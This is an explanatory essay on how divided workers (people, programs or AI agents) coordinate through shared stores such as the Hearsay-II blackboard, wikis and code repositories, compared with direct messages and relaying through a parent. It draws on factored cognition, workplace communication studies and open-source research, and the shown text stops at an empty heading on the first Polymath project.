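# Blackboards, wikis and shared scratchpads as a way for divided workers to coordinate

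## What a shared store is and what it would replace

A shared store is a place that several workers on a divided task can all read and write. A worker is a person, program or AI model that does one part of the task. Wikis and code repositories are familiar examples of shared stores, and groups of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) often keep a shared scratchpad of working notes. The oldest form in artificial intelligence is the blackboard system, which has a shared store of partial solutions, a set of specialist programs that react to what is on it, and a control part that decides which program acts next. The first was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that evolved between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. People disagree about whether workers should have a shared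 store, because knowledge can get from one worker to another in other ways, and there are also reasons to prevent it from being shared.

### One finding, three routes

Suppose a city wants to know whether an old road bridge could carry a tram line, and an engineer splits the question among twelve workers. The fourth worker goes through the repair records and finds that in 1961 a contractor replaced the steel in the two middle spans with a weaker grade. The ninth worker is using the original drawings to compute how much load the bridge can bear, and will get the wrong figure without the fourth's finding. Neither of them is aware of this, because the fourth's job is to list repairs and the ninth has no reason to doubt the drawings.

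The parent is whoever splits a task into parts and combines the answers, in this case the engineer. Workers who get different parts of a task from the same parent are siblings.

The fourth worker can message the ninth directly, which is called sibling message passing. Neither the parent nor the other ten workers see the message. This is quick, and the ninth can immediately ask questions, such as which spans are meant and how certain the date is. But the fourth has to know that another worker is computing loads, and which worker it is.

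The fourth worker can also send the finding to the parent, which can pass it to the ninth. The parent knows who has which part, so the fourth doesn't need to. But this route depends entirely on the parent, which also has eleven other workers' reports to read. It has to see the finding while the ninth is still working, recognise that it matters to the ninth's work, and pass it on without dropping the important detail.

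Or the fourth writes the finding into a shared store as an entry, which is the term for one contribution, and the ninth reads it there. The fourth no longer needs to know who wants it, and the parent no longer needs to relay it. The burden has moved to the ninth, who must look at the right time and pick out a line about steel from among everything else. The other ten can read it too, whether or not that is good for their own work. (When the traces one worker leaves in the shared work prompt what another does next, with no message to anyone in particular, the term is stigmergy.)

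### Factored cognition

An experienced engineer could probably do most of the bridge question alone. The choice of route matters more when nobody could hold the whole question in mind, which is where research on factored cognition starts. Factored cognition is the proposal to answer hard questions through many small pieces of work, each of which someone can check separately. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that studied the idea, illustrates it with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. The person may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy also gets 100 assistants, the two levels contain 10,100 assistants, and about 2,500 hours of thinking go into the answer, although no one spends more than 15 minutes on it or sees the whole problem.

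People who want to supervise AI systems care about this for two reasons. One is training. Ought wanted machine learning to help with deliberation. That requires examples to learn from, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. A model can imitate these steps, and using the model repeatedly then scales them up. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). According to the AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, systems trained this way could then help people evaluate other work.

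The other reason to divide work is to make it easier to check, since someone who cannot judge a long and difficult answer may still be able to judge one small step of it. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model with better-than-human reasoning to break complex tasks into subtasks that people can still guide. The plan depends on the "part-to-complete generalization hypothesis", roughly that if the solutions to the parts are aligned, the complete solution will be too. The paper offers a roadmap, and the hypothesis is not yet established. The bridge example shows how it could fail. A checker who saw only the ninth worker's calculation would approve it, because every step is correct, but the tram would still be too heavy.

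### What informal talk supplies

In an ordinary office, the fourth and ninth workers might have met at the coffee machine. An informal channel is communication among workers that the formal division of work does not prescribe. *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes formal communication, which follows the organisation's hierarchy as a report to the parent does, from informal communication, which cuts across it.

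Later studies of informal talk at work go back to a chapter by Kraut, Fish, Root and Chalfonte, *Informal Communication in Organizations* (1990). Whittaker, Frohlich and Daly-Jones (1994), in *Informal Workplace Communication*, report that it was one of the few studies to observe such talk directly, and that it found the talk brief, unplanned and frequent. They list the functions of this talk as getting tasks done, coordinating the group, passing on office culture, and social purposes such as team building. Their own study recorded two professionals for a working week each. The two talked face to face with 97 other people in 294 separate interactions, about 93% of them unscheduled, and half of the conversations in their own offices lasted less than 38 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that two people is a tiny sample, but their results agree with the 1990 chapter.

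Culture and team spirit probably matter less when the workers are programs. For dividing a task, informal talk has four benefits, and any replacement has to provide them too. The best examples come from *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, for which Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) interviewed managers and developers on a telecommunications product that Lucent was building at one site in Britain and one in Germany. The distance had cut off most casual conversation between the sites, which made it easier to see what such conversation does.

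The simplest benefit is that people receive useful information they didn't ask for. Developers at one of the sites had built a tool for tracing memory and processor usage. Their colleagues at the other site didn't know to ask about it, because they did not learn it existed for months, and they often spent weeks on problems it could have solved very quickly. By contrast, Whittaker and colleagues recorded a surveyor who overheard the end of a colleague's phone call about a property and remarked, unprompted, that their firm already acted for the landlord.

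Talk also lets people clear up misunderstandings quickly. According to the documentation for the Lucent product, testers who wanted to see all the faults on the system should leave a field blank. A tester at one site typed the word "blank". The developer at the other site tried for several weeks to reproduce the errors that followed, then travelled to the tester's site and saw the cause immediately. Both men had read the same text, but neither could see how the other had understood it.

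Divided workers also need to know who knows what. The Lucent developers had no easy way to find out who was responsible for a component at the other site. They looked for names at the bottom of web pages, asked a system architect, or went to one of the few colleagues who had spent time there. Making contact could take many attempts over many days. People in the same building pick up this knowledge without trying, and according to the 1990 chapter, researchers are more likely to know and respect the work of colleagues who sit near them.

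The last benefit, early notice of clashing work, is the one the bridge needed. Two Lucent developers discovered in a chance conversation that they were making contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a particular chip. They settled it in minutes. Herbsleb and Grinter point out that neither had any reason to contact the other, however easy contact might have been, because neither knew he was making an assumption. This case is hard for a shared store too, because people don't record an assumption they haven't noticed unless the form of the store makes them.

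These stories are limited evidence because they come from 18 interviews about a single project, and distance was not its only problem. The sites also differed in language and engineering background, and each feared that the company might close it and move its work to the other. Kraut and Streeter's *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* supports them with a broader survey, which had usable answers from 563 people on 65 software projects in one company. Where project members had many personal contacts outside their project, they and their managers were better informed about the project and surprises were rare. These contacts helped most when the project was uncertain. Projects that made heavier use of formal procedures, including written project documents, were no better coordinated once the analysis controlled for the kind of project. Respondents also thought that they relied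 on electronic bulletin boards and project documentation more than their value justified. Both are shared stores of a sort, so this is early evidence against using a shared store to coordinate, though it consists of people's own ratings at one point in time and the software was from around 1990.

Kraut and Streeter suggest two reasons why shared stores disappoint. People answer generously when a colleague asks them something, often going well beyond the question, but they contribute too little to an anonymous common good such as explanatory comments in source code. A large project also produces so much information that it may overwhelm readers.

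Chance conversation is also hard to create artificially. Fish and colleagues gave 23 interns and mentors at a research laboratory a video system that could connect two of them at random, to imitate a walk down the corridor. The users took up 3% of these random calls, compared with 54% of the calls that a person placed to a named colleague. They most missed having something to look at together. Nine in ten complained that they could not share work objects, and several conversations ended with one person walking to the other's office to use a blackboard. Talk and a shared store are therefore not fully separate alternatives, since a good deal of workplace talk is about a document or drawing that both people can see.

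### Recorded and reviewable

Talk leaves no record. Developers at Lucent often noticed that an interface specification was incomplete and worked out a refinement between themselves, usually without writing it down. In one case they agreed that, for speed, one component would check all the data it sent to another. The testers, who did not know this, fed the second component bad data and filed a series of bug reports about the result. Sorting out this and similar confusions took a lot of time.

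A shared store could have prevented that, because its entries can be recorded, or kept unaltered with their author and time. An entry is reviewable only if someone else can judge it from a known and manageable set of inputs, which recording alone does not guarantee. Suppose the bridge store holds 300 entries by the time the ninth worker posts a load figure. The log gives the author and the minute. To judge whether the figure is sound, a reviewer also needs to know which of the 300 entries the worker saw before writing it (its read set). If the worker saw all of them, the reviewer has 300 entries to read.

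In the later phases of the Lucent project, the documentation followed the change-management process, so each change was described, but nobody could easily learn from it how a component behaved as a whole. Developers relied on the code instead. Copies of direct messages on a mail server have the same limitation. They record the conversation, but the answer that came out of it may be no easier to check. By contrast, if a worker receives one page of input and has no contact with sibling workers, a stranger can check its answer against that page, even if nobody archives it. Factored cognition makes work reviewable in this way, by limiting what each worker sees.

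### Counting the links

The usual argument for a store is that it needs fewer links. Among *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so twelve workers form 66 pairs but need only 12 links to a store. For 24 workers the figures are 276 and 24, and for the 100 assistants in Ought's thought experiment they are 4,950 and 100. Pairs are the right unit for counting talk because 83% of the interactions that Whittaker and colleagues recorded were between two people. Kraut and Streeter argue that large projects cannot rely on personal contact alone, both because of the burden of so many pairwise conversations and because what people say to each other is soon lost.

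Counting links overstates the store's advantage, though. Routing everything through the parent also takes only 12 links, so the store's advantage over that arrangement must be that no single reader has to relay everything. The link count also leaves out the effort of reading. If each of the twelve workers posts one entry and reads everyone else's, they read 12 × 11 = 132 entries in total, the same number as if each had sent its finding directly to all the others. A store saves attention only when workers can safely leave most of it unread, and the ninth worker, who did not know that the steel had changed, would have had to guess which entries were safe to skip.

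Those who favour a shared store think a finding should be available to any worker who turns out to need it, with a record of where it came from. Others would keep workers apart, because somebody else can check an answer that comes from a small, known set of inputs, and because a worker who has not seen another's mistake cannot copy it. The third position is to let workers talk to each other because, as Herbsleb and Grinter argue, no plan or specification foresees everything, and workers will need to reach each other when one fails.

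## The case for a shared store from Hearsay-II

Like Herbsleb and Grinter, the designers of Hearsay-II at Carnegie-Mellon University assumed that no plan foresees everything, but they drew a different conclusion. They reasoned that if nobody can say in advance which step should follow which, the findings so far should determine the next step, and every worker should be able to read those findings. Their workers were programs, each with one kind of knowledge about speech, such as how syllables make up words or which words the grammar allows side by side. All the programs read from and wrote to the blackboard, and none called another or sent it a message.

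### Why nobody could plan the steps

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work as part of a speech programme that ran from 1971 to 1976. It wanted a system that would accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain that this was hard because both speaking and listening introduce errors. Speakers vary their pronunciation, pause and repeat themselves, and the room adds noise. The listener's theories of speech are also imprecise, so a program can apply its rules perfectly and still produce the wrong word. These uncertainties multiply. A listener who cannot decide between "till" and "tell" before "Bob", or between "brings" and "rings" after it, has four candidate phrases.

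Some parts of a recording are much clearer than others, and the clear parts come in different places each time. A system that works in an order fixed in advance does not take advantage of this, whether it starts from every sentence the grammar allows and works down to the sounds, or starts from the sounds and builds up. Both methods also produce far too many candidates to examine.

Erman and colleagues chose to work on fragments instead. A fragment stands for every complete interpretation that contains it, so rejecting it eliminates them all. Fragments can also support each other: a word becomes more credible if it fits both the sound and the words on either side. Each kind of knowledge may rule out only a few alternatives, but several kinds together can often leave a single credible one. For that to happen, the grammar program must be able to use the acoustics program's findings, and nobody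 knows beforehand which finding will matter.

Other groups in the DARPA programme let their programs call each other. In HWIM (Hear What I Mean), a system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, a control program called the others as subroutines, and each call included the data that the caller treated as relevant. Somebody therefore has to know in advance who needs what, as when everything goes through the parent. Erman and colleagues point out that with a blackboard, a program can use a result without specifying which program can produce it, and the producing program does not need to specify which others will use it. The fourth worker on the bridge was in this position.

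Designers at the Stanford Research Institute disagreed. They thought purely indirect communication would waste "a large potential for mutual guidance", and they gave a central control program much more power. Their system never ran fully on a large vocabulary, so its performance cannot show which design was better.

The blackboard also helped the people who built Hearsay-II to work separately. A phonetician and a linguist could each write a program without understanding the other's. Over three years the team wrote about 40 such programs, most of which took one or two people between a few months and a few years. The first complete version, in January 1976, got about nine in ten sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had replaced nearly all of it with a version that worked. Erman and Lesser (1978), in *Hearsay-II*, credit the speed of this change to the blackboard's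 uniform format, which often let a programmer rewrite one program without changing the rest.

### How the machine works

The blackboard has levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, from smallest to largest. Each entry is a hypothesis about what the speaker said during one stretch of time. It has a label (such as the word "Feldman"), a start and end time, and a credibility rating (from 0 to 100 in the published example). Incompatible hypotheses about the same stretch compete, and all of them can stay on the board. Links connect each hypothesis to the lower-level ones that support it, so a person can trace a phrase back to the sounds, and two rival phrases can share a word without any program having to identify it twice.

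Each specialist program, or knowledge source, has a condition and an action. The condition describes a situation on the board where the program could contribute, and the action makes the contribution. For example, one knowledge source turns sound segments into syllable hypotheses. A new syllable satisfies the condition of another knowledge source, which looks up words that contain it, and of the rating program, which responds to any new or changed hypothesis. The syllable program contains no instruction to start either of them.

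Checking every condition against the whole board after every change would be slow, so each knowledge source declares in advance which kinds of change should trigger it. A monitor watches for those changes and adds the source's condition program to a queue when one occurs. If that program finds a suitable set of hypotheses when it runs, it adds the corresponding action to the same queue.

More than 200 tasks were often waiting at the same time, and the system could run only some of them, so a scheduler chose among them using two descriptions of each waiting action. The stimulus frame was the set of hypotheses that had satisfied the action's condition. The response frame outlined the changes the action would probably make. For the program that turned syllables into words, these were new word hypotheses in a stretch of time that included the syllable. The scheduler combined these descriptions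 with information about the whole board to estimate how much each action would help to recognise the sentence. It then ran the action with the highest priority and repeated the process. It gave more weight to credible hypotheses and to long ones, and less to a leading hypothesis that had gone some time without becoming part of anything larger.

Erman and colleagues call this opportunistic problem solving, because the system works wherever its data and methods are currently most promising. The scheduler does part of a parent's job by choosing which program acts next, but it does not carry findings between programs and has no built-in knowledge of what any particular program does.

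Many later systems adopted the same organisation but controlled it differently. Nii calls the concept underlying them all the "blackboard model". Her "blackboard framework" adds a detailed description of the components and how they behave, to help people turn the concept into a working system.

### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of artificial intelligence abstracts. Erman and colleagues follow one question through 39 steps. The user already has a list of papers and asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The question takes 2.25 seconds to say.

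The early steps go upwards in a fixed order. One program cuts the recording into segments and compares each with 98 stored sound patterns. Another groups the segments into syllables, usually with several candidates for each position. A third looks up words that contain those syllables, checks how well their pronunciations match the segments, and posts 90 words. Only four of these are right ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), and two spoken words, "any" and "Feigenbaum", are missing.

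Single words are too unreliable to build on, so in step 6 another program looks for adjacent words in the recording that the grammar allows as neighbours. It posts four starting points, or islands: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The grammar program accepts all four as possible pieces of a sentence, although the speaker said only two of them, "are" and "and Feldman".

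The system now tries to extend the islands. The grammar allows 292 words after an opening "are", and comparing them with the sound eliminates 277. Of the 15 that remain, the surname "Reddy" has the best rating, 85, while "any" has 65. The system puts both "are Reddy" (rated 91) and "are any" (rated 86) on the board. A system that worked from left to right and always followed the best rating would try to continue "are Reddy".

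The scheduler turns to the end of the sentence instead. Of the hundred words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 fit the sound. The scheduler gives priority to "Feigenbaum", rated 80, because it is much longer than "Reddy", which has a higher rating. Working backwards, the programs find "by", which the word program put on the board in step 5, and form "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", rated 84. They also try "about", "cite" and "not" in place of "by", and each of those phrases gets 83, one point less than the correct phrase.

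Next the programs look for a word that could come before "by" and find "any", which has been on the board since work on the start of the sentence twelve steps earlier. The program that joins words to phrases adds it, then detects that "any" is also the last word of "are any". It checks that the combination is grammatical and merges the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. Mergers like this happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of them were correct.

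This is the benefit that the bridge engineers needed. Hearsay-II put "any" on the board while trying to extend "are". That step wasn't meant to help a search from the other end of the sentence, but the word was already there when it became useful to that search. The comparison isn't perfect, because the same few programs worked on both ends at different times, rather like a worker finding a note they had made earlier for another purpose.

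The system keeps searching because a better sentence might still exist. A stopping program removes several dozen hypotheses that are unlikely to beat the one it has, and the search tries the rest. The search gets as far as "are Reddy cited by" before it runs out of promising extensions. The system then accepts the correct sentence and produces a database query for the listed papers by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

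### What the tests found

At the end of 1976 the team tested the system on 23 new utterances by one speaker, averaging seven words each. The vocabulary had 1,011 words. The system produced the wrong database query for 9% of the sentences (the semantic error rate) and got at least one word wrong in 19%. Erman and colleagues say that these results came close to DARPA's goals. However, the goals called for many speakers, and 9% of 23 sentences is only two, so one more wrong query would have raised the semantic error rate to 13%.

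The test showed that a system with a blackboard could do a hard task reasonably well, but not how much the blackboard contributed, because the team did not report a version in which the same knowledge sources worked without one. HWIM, where programs called each other directly, misinterpreted 56% of its test sentences. That is only weak evidence for the blackboard, because HWIM was answering questions about travel in a language that allowed far more words at each point.

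Two experiments tested the opportunistic part of the design more directly. One compared the system with a version that did not choose among the waiting tasks, but repeatedly ran every condition program and then every action they had triggered. That version got at least one word wrong in 48% of the utterances. The version with the scheduler did so in 29% and took less than half the processing time.

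The other experiment compared the island method with a search that began from single words at the start of the utterance and moved from left to right. The left-to-right search had an error rate of 53%, and the island method 33%. On utterances that both recognised correctly, the island method needed 70% as much processing time. The two experiments used different configurations, including different grammars and test data, so their figures cannot be compared with each other or with the 9% from the final test.

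Both experiments kept the blackboard and changed only the order of work, so they support half of the designers' argument, that the current state of the board should determine the next step. They don't show that a board is better than messages.

Researchers on HWIM and on the Stanford Research Institute's system found instead that islands did worse in their tests than some kinds of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues think this is because those systems started from single words, whose ratings were unreliable, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of words. When Hearsay-II started from single words, islands did worse there too. Going straight to the highest-rated entry helps only if the ratings are reliable.

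That is also why opportunism failed at the lower levels of the board. In earlier versions, a program that produced an interesting segment or syllable immediately set off work at the levels above and below. Erman and colleagues call this "ineffective and harmful", because the ratings at those levels were too inaccurate to guide the search. Even at the word level, the programs that worked up from the sound found only about 75% of the words the speaker had said. On average, a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth, against about 20 incorrect ones. The September version therefore finished each low level before starting the next, which is why the first steps of the Feigenbaum example follow a fixed order.

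Reacting to each change as it arrives also makes the programs more complicated. Erman and Lesser explain that when new information contradicts an earlier decision, a program has to revise that decision and perhaps everything that depended on it. At the lower levels, the team got no benefit from this extra work.

### What did not belong on the board

The team first tried to put much of each specialist program's internal work on the board, and this either failed completely or made the system intolerably slow. Most of the programs needed their own kind of working data. The program that looked for word sequences, for example, used a table showing which of the 1,011 words the grammar allowed to follow each word. Breaking such a table up into hypotheses with time spans and ratings brought no benefit.

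Early versions of the grammar program kept half-finished analyses of phrases on the board. Erman and Lesser report that it ran about 100 times faster when the programmers gave it a private data structure instead. They similarly changed how the system checked whether a predicted word matched the sound. At first, several programs shared this check by making small changes to the board, and one word could require between ten and a hundred program runs. In the September version, a single program did the whole check privately and posted the outcome. It sometimes had to repeat calculations that the earlier programs would have shared, but the team preferred it because it was more efficient.

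The same concern affected what programs passed to each other. In the example, the grammar program predicted 292 words after "are", nearly all of them wrong. Creating a full hypothesis for each would have taken a lot of computation, so the system attached a compact list of predictions to the phrase and created entries only for words that passed the sound check.

The board did not add much overhead, provided that each program did a reasonable amount of work when it ran. Watching for changes took about 4% of the total running time, and scheduling took 5% to 7%. The overhead became a problem when contributions were very small. If other kinds of workers are similar, a shared store should hold results that somebody else might use, and most working notes should stay private. But a worker cannot always tell which is which. The fourth worker on the bridge, for example, might well have treated the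 grade of the steel as a detail not worth sharing.

Requests were also awkward, a problem that hardly exists in conversation, where people can just ask. A hypothesis records something that may be true, so it is a poor way to ask for something. A control program that posted a hypothesis to get more candidate words in one part of the recording would have to know what kind of entry would set off the right program, and then the two programs would no longer be independent. The September version used special goal entries to tell the word program how many words to produce. Erman and Lesser proposed going further, with a separate type of entry for goals that any suitable program could respond to.

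They also found it hard to see how important a single entry was. A hypothesis contained information mainly about itself, so finding out which larger interpretations depended on it required tracing the links. Several waiting tasks might concern the same phrase, with one checking a word in it and another trying to extend it, but the scheduler couldn't easily detect this.

The designers also gave up the ideal of complete independence. A program that could assume nothing about the others had to guard against anything they might have done to the board, and Erman and Lesser concluded that this was not worthwhile. In practice, programmers made some assumptions about the kind of work other programs did, without needing to know which programs did it. The system remained easy to change, but the programmers had to agree on some conventions before their programs could cooperate through the board.

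### Harpy

Harpy, also from Carnegie-Mellon, was the only system that clearly met and exceeded DARPA's targets, and it did not use a blackboard. It had the same vocabulary, grammar and programs for dividing the sound into segments as Hearsay-II, but it used its knowledge differently. Before anyone spoke, a compiler built a single network from the grammar, the pronunciations of the words and the rules for how words run together. Each path through the network was a sentence that the grammar allowed. The network for the 1,011-word language had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

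To recognise an utterance, Harpy goes through the segments once, from left to right, and scores each path on how well it matches the sound so far. It keeps the paths whose scores are within a set distance of the best one and drops the others. It keeps few paths when one is well ahead, but when the sound is ambiguous, many have similar scores, so it keeps more and slows down. It typically matches only about 3% of the nodes.

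Harpy had a semantic error rate of 5%, against 9% for Hearsay-II in the official test of September 1976, and needed about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues consider the results directly comparable because both systems had the same tasks and test data, but the table they reprint appears to list 184 test sentences for Harpy and only 22 for Hearsay-II. Even so, nobody on the Hearsay-II side disputed that Harpy had won.

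They suggest three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy:

- Harpy was so efficient that it could keep unpromising paths for longer, and was less likely to throw away the right one. Hearsay-II had to discard candidates earlier.
- Some of the knowledge in Hearsay-II was weaker, especially its rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The researchers regard this as an accident of history, because Hearsay-II could have used Harpy's rules.
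- Harpy's builders had debugged and tuned it much more thoroughly. Tests cost less to run, and they had settled on its structure earlier, whereas the Hearsay-II team reorganised their system very late in the project.

The researchers admit that it is hard to determine exactly why Harpy outperformed Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II's weaker rules have no bearing on the value of blackboards, but the efficiency of Harpy's search is evidence against them. Harpy's tuning is also some evidence against them, because its tests were quick to run partly due to its design.

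All of Harpy's knowledge had to take one highly stylised form, and developers struggled to add new kinds. Its network also grew very large as the language became more complex. Erman and colleagues conclude that a system like Hearsay-II is worth its overhead when nobody has an adequate explicit procedure for the task. Once somebody finds one, it is better to compile it and run it directly.

This narrows the case for a shared store considerably. A firm that has assessed fifty old bridges has learned that load calculations depend on the repair records, and its engineer can routinely send those records to the ninth worker. The argument from Hearsay-II applies to the first few bridges, when nobody yet knows which findings affect which calculations. But even an experienced firm may meet a bridge where an unusual finding matters, and its routine would not cover it.

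### Dividing the board

Every program in Hearsay-II could read the whole board, but that is not always possible when the workers are on separate machines or the problem is too large for any one of them to see in full. *Distributed Interpretation* (Lesser and Erman, 1980) presents a model for this situation that spreads the work over several processors, or nodes, with Hearsay-II as a central component. Each node has a limited view of the problem, and the connections between nodes have too little bandwidth for them to share everything.

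Each node therefore starts with the incomplete data it has, forms tentative hypotheses and sends some of them to other nodes, which can combine them with their own. Sending partial results instead of raw data is meant to use much less bandwidth and reduce the time nodes spend waiting for each other.

There was some reason to expect this to work, because Hearsay-II already had to cope with wrong or missing entries. One program often had the chance to correct another's mistake. In a simulation with several processors, the system recognised speech just as accurately when the team switched off the locks that protected entries from conflicting changes. Lesser and Erman tested the distributed model with the Hearsay-II speech system, in experiments that Erman and colleagues describe as validating it. Like the scheduling experiments, these concerned a single task, in which every node could use the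 grammar and the recording to check what it received.

The distributed version is between a shared store and sibling message passing. Nodes still send results as hypotheses that the receiver can test against its own evidence, but a worker can no longer find everything the others have found. Something has to determine which hypotheses each node sends and where. In the bridge case, the fourth worker would again need to know that somebody else was interested in the steel.

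## The case for a shared store from wikis, open source and public mathematics

Wikipedia and many open-source software projects have far more workers than Hearsay-II had programs, and usually nobody decides which findings each worker should receive. People change an article or the code, and others see the change and respond. These projects suggest that a large group can coordinate through the thing it is making. In the bridge example, the twelve workers would all edit one table of the bridge's parts. The fourth worker would correct the steel grade for the middle spans, and the ninth would read the corrected grade from the table when computing the load.

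### Stigmergy

The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the term for this, stigmergy, in 1959 to describe how insects coordinate. Termites building a nest tend to drop their mud on existing piles instead of starting their own, so each load of mud affects where the next one goes. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, explains that this let Grassé resolve the "coordination paradox" that a colony looks organised although each insect seems to be working alone. The state of the nest prompts the next task, so the work happens in the right order without a plan, a supervisor or any contact between the insects. Ants find food in a similar way, by following scent trails that earlier ants have left. Heylighen points out in *Stigmergy* that no ant compares the possible routes, because the trail already marks which one to take.

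Heylighen's general definition requires only that the trace of one action in some medium stimulates another action. In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016), he applies it to ant trails, self-organising chemical reactions and edits to Wikipedia. The definition covers what these cases have in common, but it is too broad to predict when a group of people will coordinate well. A termite can respond to a pile of mud without interpreting it, whereas the ninth worker has to understand what a different steel grade means for the load. A trace also exists only after somebody has done some work, so two people who are about to do the same job get no warning from it.

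### How a Wikipedia article works

Most readers see only the current text of a Wikipedia article. Its history page lists the earlier versions, each with the account that saved it, the time and often a one-line summary of the change. Anyone can compare two versions to see which words are different. An editor who objects to a change can revert it, which means restoring the earlier text. The software saves the revert as another version, so the rejected text stays in the history. (Administrators can hide a version, for example if it is libellous.)

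Each article also has a talk page, with its own history, where editors discuss what the article should say. Editors have personal talk pages too. A message there is addressed to one person, like a sibling message, but everybody else can read it. Each editor can also keep a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the pages they follow.

These tools provide some of what the Lucent developers lost when distance cut off their casual conversation. The history shows who has worked on a passage and might be able to explain it. The watchlist alerts editors to changes, but only on pages they have chosen in advance. If the bridge workers had a wiki, the ninth might watch the page on loads and miss a change to the page on repairs.

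Wikipedia's record of an edit shows a reviewer the text immediately before and after the change, but not what else the editor had read, so the edit is only partly reviewable. Whether reviewers can check an edit is also a separate question from how often they catch a false statement.

### When extra editors help

More editors bring more knowledge to an article, but they also have more to agree on. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (2008), Kittur and Kraut tested whether an article's quality was related to the number of editors and the way they coordinated. They used quality grades given by Wikipedia volunteers, from "stub" to "featured article". They measured explicit coordination, in which people plan the article by discussing it, using edits to the talk page. They measured implicit coordination, in which a few people give the article its structure by doing most of the work,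 using how unevenly the editing was distributed.

The usual measure of how unevenly edits are divided among editors is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 when one person makes nearly all of them. If one of twelve editors makes 109 edits and the other eleven make one each, it is about 0.8.

Extra editors improved an article's quality only when the group coordinated appropriately, and otherwise lowered it. Concentrating the work among a few people helped more when there were many editors, but the benefit of discussion did not grow with the number of editors. Both kinds of coordination helped more while an article was still taking shape. The data are observational, so something else about an article, such as its subject, might affect both its quality and how people edit it. If the results are right, though, a shared page is not enough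 for a crowd to write well together, and the crowd does better when a few people have built a structure that the others can add to.

The kind of task matters as well. Twenty people can easily divide up the work of checking footnotes, but not the work of reorganising an article. Kittur, Lee and Kraut argue in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that work on Wikipedia can be deeply interdependent, and that this may determine whether adding editors is worthwhile. In their analysis of article ratings and review comments, additional editors helped with work that needed little coordination and could hurt where it needed a lot.

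Wikipedia is also an unusually successful wiki. In *Beyond Wikipedia*, Kittur and Kraut (2010) compared it with 6,811 public wikis on the hosting service Wikia, which together had 5 million pages and a million editors. Very few of these wikis became highly successful and stayed active. On both Wikipedia and the Wikia sites, a core group seemed to make most of the edits, and communication grew to 10–15% of all edits. Wikipedia relied much more on written rules. Edits to policy and procedure pages reached 10% of its total, compared with about 3% on the other wikis.

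The researchers used reverts as a sign of conflict. The number of editors was the most important predictor of reverts, and months with a larger share of talk about articles tended to come before months with more reverts. The researchers could not tell whether the talk caused the conflict or was a symptom of it. As the wikis grew, talk became more effective at managing conflict, which seems to contradict the 2008 finding that discussion was no more useful with many editors than with few. But the earlier study measured article quality, and talk may reduce conflict in a large group without improving its articles.

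### Code without discussion

Wikipedia's editors talk so much that it is hard to tell how far the articles themselves help them coordinate. Bolici, Howison and Crowston, in *Coordination without discussion?*, looked for programmers who had worked together without any discussion. They studied Fire and Gaim, two open-source instant-messaging programs whose volunteer developers had no shared workplace. Howison had already gone through about two months of each project's code changes, release notes, mailing lists, forums and issue trackers by hand. From these he had reconstructed 103 tasks, each leading to a change in the software, and the 786 actions that contributed to them.

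In 83 of the tasks, only one person wrote code. The researchers expected a lot of discussion in the other 20, because two or more programmers were changing the same thing, but found discussion between programmers in only six. In one of the remaining 14, somebody posted a fix for two bugs in Gaim. A few days later another developer replaced it with a different fix, commenting "This looks much better", and the lead developer then closed the bug report. In another, two Fire developers changed the file-transfer code 31 times in 25 days without any recorded discussion.

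Bolici and colleagues suggest that these programmers coordinated through the code itself, since each could see what the others had done and continue from there. But the archives did not include private email or chat, which the programmers may have used to coordinate, since they were writing chat programs. The researchers doubt that there was much hidden discussion, because the developers rarely mention any in the surviving messages. In a later paper, *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, they acknowledge that they could not obtain the chat logs for the period and so could not rule out such discussion.

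That paper quotes a chat between two Fire developers. One asks whether the other has noticed his changes to the program's "about" box. The other replies that he has just downloaded the latest code after not looking at it for a while. Bolici and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers expected each other to follow changes in the code. But one of them had not been doing so, and the other found out through the chat.

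Another explanation for the lack of discussion, suggested by the 83 solo tasks, is that the volunteers mostly chose work that one person could do alone. Howison argues that this suits people without deadlines, but can be slow and unreliable. In one Gaim example, a developer reported a bug in May and suggested how to fix it, but it wasn't fixed until August. The engineer on the bridge probably could not wait that long for the ninth worker to notice the steel.

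Code has an advantage over other shared stores because people can run it. A developer can test a change against everything already in the repository and see the result immediately, so experimenting with the code can replace some of the quick exchanges of a conversation. The two Lucent developers with contradictory assumptions about a chip might have discovered the conflict this way, even if neither had noticed making an assumption. But they would first have had to write the relevant parts and combine them. Bolici and colleagues point out that a repository contains little evidence of what others are working on or plan to do next.

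Nobody can run an encyclopedia article, or most of a report on a bridge, the way they run code. But part of the bridge work could behave like code. If the shared table were a spreadsheet that computed the loads, the ninth worker's result would update automatically when the fourth worker changed the steel grade. This works only for connections that somebody has thought to build into the spreadsheet.

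### The first Polymath project

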